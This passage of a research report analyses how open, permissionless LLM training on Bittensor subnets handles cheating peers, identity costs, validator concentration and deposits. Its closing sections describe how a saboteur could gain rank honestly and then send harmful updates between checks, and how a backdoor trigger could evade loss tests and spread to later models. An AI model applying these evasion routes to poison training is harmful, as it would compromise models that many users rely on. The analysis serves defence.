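Updates came from at least 70 slot numbers over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a slot can pass from one owner to another. But the number could also be too high, since one party may hold several slots, or leave and return in a different one. The count is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the number of people or companies behind the updates, and it can't be used to tell how many returned under new names.

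The paper compares the model with two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, whose organisers admitted only approved peers, and with models each trained in a single data centre. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a text. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
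|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved peers | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved peers | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

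Covenant-72B matched older data-centre models of similar size despite open admission. Comparing it with INTELLECT-1 and Psyche reveals little about the effect of approving peers, because the models also differ in size, data and training method. Judging by parameters times tokens, Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, considers the model comparable to those of 2023 or 2024 and a little dated for 2026.

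The hardware requirement also made identities expensive, since a party that wanted to hold five places honestly had to run 40 B200 processors. The requirement probably did more to limit Sybils in this run than any rule on the blockchain, but it also excluded nearly everyone, and a system for phones could not impose it.

### How much rests on one validator

In Gauntlet, several validators score peers, but not all of their scores affect the model. Bittensor uses a method called Yuma consensus to combine the scores into payments. It takes a median weighted by each validator's stake (the TAO held in its name) and cuts off scores too far from that median. For simplicity, Gauntlet takes the list of top peers from the validator with the most stake, which also supplies the copy of the model that new and restarting peers download. Validators with less stake can reduce a peer's pay but can't remove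 its update from the model.

This validator is in the position of a federated learning server. It could leave out honest peers or admit its own, and outsiders would notice only by repeating its tests. Lidin and colleagues write that future versions could decentralise both tasks.

Even a vote weighted by stake could depend on a few parties. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In over half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. That percentage is hard to interpret because some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the data but a subnet usually has only 256 slots, so most of those wallets must have come and gone. The median concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, was 0.089, about what eleven equal holders would produce. The data end just before a major change to Bittensor's rules. Lui and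 Sun both work at FLock.io, another blockchain AI company.

Lui and Sun also found that a peer's pay correlated more strongly with its own stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with its performance rating (0.1 to 0.3). This suggests that pay was a poor measure of quality on many subnets. It does not show that stake causes higher pay, since successful peers may leave their earnings staked.

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026 in a dispute over control of the network, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the three-person group that approves upgrades and of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his holdings, which affects payments as any sale does. The Block's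 *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported that he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the group. The dispute rests on their conflicting statements, but it shows that an open run can depend heavily on a few people even if anyone may join as a peer.

Steeves relaunched the subnet within days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an enthusiastic account from a Bittensor news site, explains that peers no longer combine updates. Each submits a complete model, and the one with the lowest loss on 10,000 samples receives all the rewards until another beats it. The first model had 0.9 billion parameters, and the lead changed 11 times in the first 372 evaluations. Teutonic doesn't need reputation scores because it ignores past behaviour, so a peer that leaves and rejoins has no record, good or bad,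 to leave behind.

### IOTA repeats the peers' work

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks peers more strictly, which another Bittensor subnet planned to launch in June 2025. Each peer trains only a few layers of the model, so it needs less memory than in Gauntlet. A central orchestrator assigns the layers and decides when to merge the results. Validators pick peers at random and repeat their calculations, and the peers don't know when this happens.

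Validators that repeat a peer's work can detect any deviation large enough to measure, even one that doesn't raise the loss, but only in the peers they are watching. Suppose five validators each watch a different one of 50 peers between two merges. A peer that always cheats then has a 10% chance of being checked in each period and a 35% chance of going unchecked for ten periods. IOTA also lacks an advantage of Gauntlet, where peers can improve the training method, because its validators have to reproduce the work.

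Peers check each other during merging too. IOTA splits each layer into sections and assigns one to each pair of peers working on that layer, and both peers average it. If their results differ, at least one of them is wrong. In the published illustration, ten dishonest peers among 50 stood out clearly. But if all ten belonged to one party, that party would control both copies of 45 of the 1,225 sections, or 3.7%, and could submit matching false results for them.

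A third method, CLASP, looks for peers whose involvement raises the loss. Quinque and colleagues tested it only in a toy model with 25 peers, assuming that malicious peers raise the loss by 10%. They left CLASP out of the first release. All their results predate the launch, so they don't show how IOTA copes with real participants.

In IOTA, a peer's score also expires after a fixed time. Quinque and colleagues expected this to be less than ten hours, because a longer period would keep bad peers on the network. An expelled peer would therefore lose little by rejoining under a new name. It would have to pay the registration fee again and wait for the next full merge, which is designed to happen several times per hour.

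### What a new name costs

Bittensor charges a non-refundable fee for each registration, according to its *Registration burn*. The fee rises by 26% with every registration and halves every 72 minutes, within default limits of 0.0005 and 100 TAO. At $294 per TAO, the price TAO had recovered to after Covenant AI's announcement, these limits are about 15 cents and $29,400.

The increases make it expensive to register many times quickly. Starting from the minimum fee, ten registrations in quick succession would cost about $5 in total, and 50 would cost about $59,000. A patient attacker can avoid this by spacing registrations out, because the fee takes only 24 minutes to fall back after a 26% increase. Spread over 20 hours, 50 registrations would cost about $7 if nobody else registered. On a busy subnet, the fee settles near what other peers are willing to pay. Neither Gauntlet paper reports what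 peers paid to join.

According to Learn Bittensor, peers on the Gauntlet subnet could earn up to 28 TAO a day, so the top earners would recover even the maximum fee of 100 TAO in four days.

A new identity also needs to keep its slot. According to Bittensor's *Mining*, a subnet has 256 slots by default, and when it is full, each newcomer replaces the participant that earns least. Newcomers have some protection from replacement at first, usually for about 14 hours under the default settings. They also initially earn less than established peers that perform equally well, because part of the payment formula builds up gradually. These lower early earnings are a small version of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

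Lui and Sun's data suggest that turnover is high. They counted 121,567 wallets over nearly two years. If all 64 subnets had 256 slots each, that is about seven wallets per slot. Nobody knows how many of the wallets belonged to people who had lost an earlier slot.

### What becomes of a departing peer's record

When a peer leaves, its slot goes to someone else. The record of its payments stays on the blockchain, but what happens to its reputation depends on the validators' own software. If a validator stores scores by slot number, a peer can erase a bad record by losing its slot and registering the same hotkey again. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* therefore advises validators to store scores by hotkey and keep them after a peer leaves. Lidin and colleagues don't specify what happens to a returning peer's OpenSkill rating.

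A new hotkey starts with no record. In Gauntlet, it begins with a score of 0, which is better for the system than the full starting score in *Fed-Credit* or FPP. A peer whose μ has fallen nearly to 0 gains little from a new hotkey, though it does shed a poor OpenSkill rating, and a peer with a negative μ improves it by switching.

Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) describes two features added in July 2026 to track and deter such peers. The first links an old key to a new one when the owner formally replaces it, so validators can extend a ban to the new key. A cheat can avoid the link by registering an unrelated key.

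The second is a deposit. A subnet can lock part of the registration fee and release it gradually as the peer earns rewards. If validators stop scoring a peer, it earns nothing and the rest of its deposit stays locked. The deposit remains attached to the hotkey after the peer leaves and counts towards the fee if the same hotkey returns. A new hotkey has to pay the full fee. Taostats' *Miner collateral* confirms that the feature works on the main network but is off unless a subnet turns it on. The feature was introduced too late for Covenant-72B to use.

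Bittensor's own example overstates how well a deposit deters cheating. A cheat pays a fee of 10 TAO, earns 80 before validators notice, and then starts again under a new hotkey. Without a deposit, its profit is 70 TAO. With a deposit, the network keeps 1 TAO of the fee, locks the other 9, and releases 0.2 TAO for each TAO earned. The cheat recovers the whole deposit once it has earned 45 TAO, so its profit rises to 79 TAO.

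A deposit helps only if the subnet raises the total fee. Suppose it still keeps 10 TAO but also locks 50, and releases half a TAO for each TAO the peer earns. A cheat then has to earn 40 TAO before detection to break even, instead of 10. An honest peer needs 60 TAO to join and gets all 50 back only after earning 100. Friedman and Resnick's entry fee involves the same trade-off.

### Saboteurs who do not want the reward

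All these rules assume that participants want to earn TAO. The completed runs are reasonable evidence that the rules work on such people, since many strangers had a financial reason to skimp on the work and both models still turned out well. The runs are weaker evidence about saboteurs, who want to damage the model and don't mind losing the fee or the deposit. Neither Gauntlet paper describes a test with a planted saboteur or a search of the finished model for backdoors.

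A saboteur could first behave well to reach the top 15, earning rewards in the meantime, and then send harmful updates between loss tests. If 25 peers are active and the validator tests five per round, each peer has an 80% chance of avoiding the test in any round and a 51% chance of avoiding it three rounds in a row. The quick checks don't measure whether an update is harmful. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer can send a bad update before its score falls, and that some malicious behaviour may never be detected.

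The open training runs limit the damage by scaling all updates to the same length before combining them. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, every parameter then moved up or down by the same fixed amount, so even an extreme update could not cause a large jump. Lidin and colleagues write that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious peers, but give no figures. Covenant-72B used a similar limit based on the median length. These limits should make it hard for a single saboteur to wreck a model openly, but one with eight of the 15 places could outvote the others in every round until the validator removed it.

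A backdoor would be harder to notice because the loss test, like *AutoDFL*'s accuracy test, uses ordinary inputs, so an update that plants a hidden trigger could still earn a high score. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single malicious participant made its neighbours' language models refuse 48–63% of requests containing a hidden trigger. A check on incoming updates cut that rate to at most 2.2%, but this was a controlled fine-tuning experiment, not an open training run.

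Teutonic's contest between complete models could make a backdoor more dangerous. A saboteur would first have to beat the leading model on ordinary text, which takes skill and computing power. But if the saboteur succeeded, the next challengers might build on the winning model and copy its backdoor, even after the saboteur had left.
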